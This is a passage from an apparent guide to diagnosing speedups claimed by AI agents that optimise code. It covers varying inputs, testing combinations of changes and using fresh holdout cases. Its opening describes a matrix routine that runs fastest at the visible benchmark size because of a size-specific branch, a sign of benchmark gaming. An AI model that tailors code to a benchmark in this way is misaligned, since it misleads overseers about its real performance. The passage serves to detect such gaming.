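To confirm a suspected cause, the operator can change one thing, most simply the input, and measure again. If the matrix routine is much faster at n = 512 than at 511 or 513, it probably has a branch for that size or an algorithm that needs a power of two. The operator can tell which by trying 2,048, a power of two outside the visible benchmark.

Changing the program gives more direct evidence of the cause. The matrix routine would show no gap without its size check, so the check accounts for the whole gap.

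This is harder when the changes depend on each other. Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three changes the agent had made to a program that simulates quantum circuits. One change delayed the loading of large software libraries. Alone, it made the program 1.01 times as fast. Added to a version that already sent more circuits to a simpler simulator, it made the program 6.3 to 6.4 times as fast, because those circuits no longer needed the libraries. Removing one change at a time from the finished program would therefore count the same speedup more than once. Testing every combination is practical only for a few suspected changes, since ten changes would require 1,024 versions.

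It also helps to check that the application uses the changed code. In another task, an agent optimised a matrix routine and then noticed that the compiled program was identical to the old one, because the application called a different routine.

If the harness saved each incumbent program, the operator can run all of them on the fresh and shifted cases and find the round at which the scores separate, which is round 3 in the matrix example. The operator can then start by examining the change made in that round. If the operator goes back to an earlier version because it did better on these cases, the final score must again come from a newly drawn holdout.
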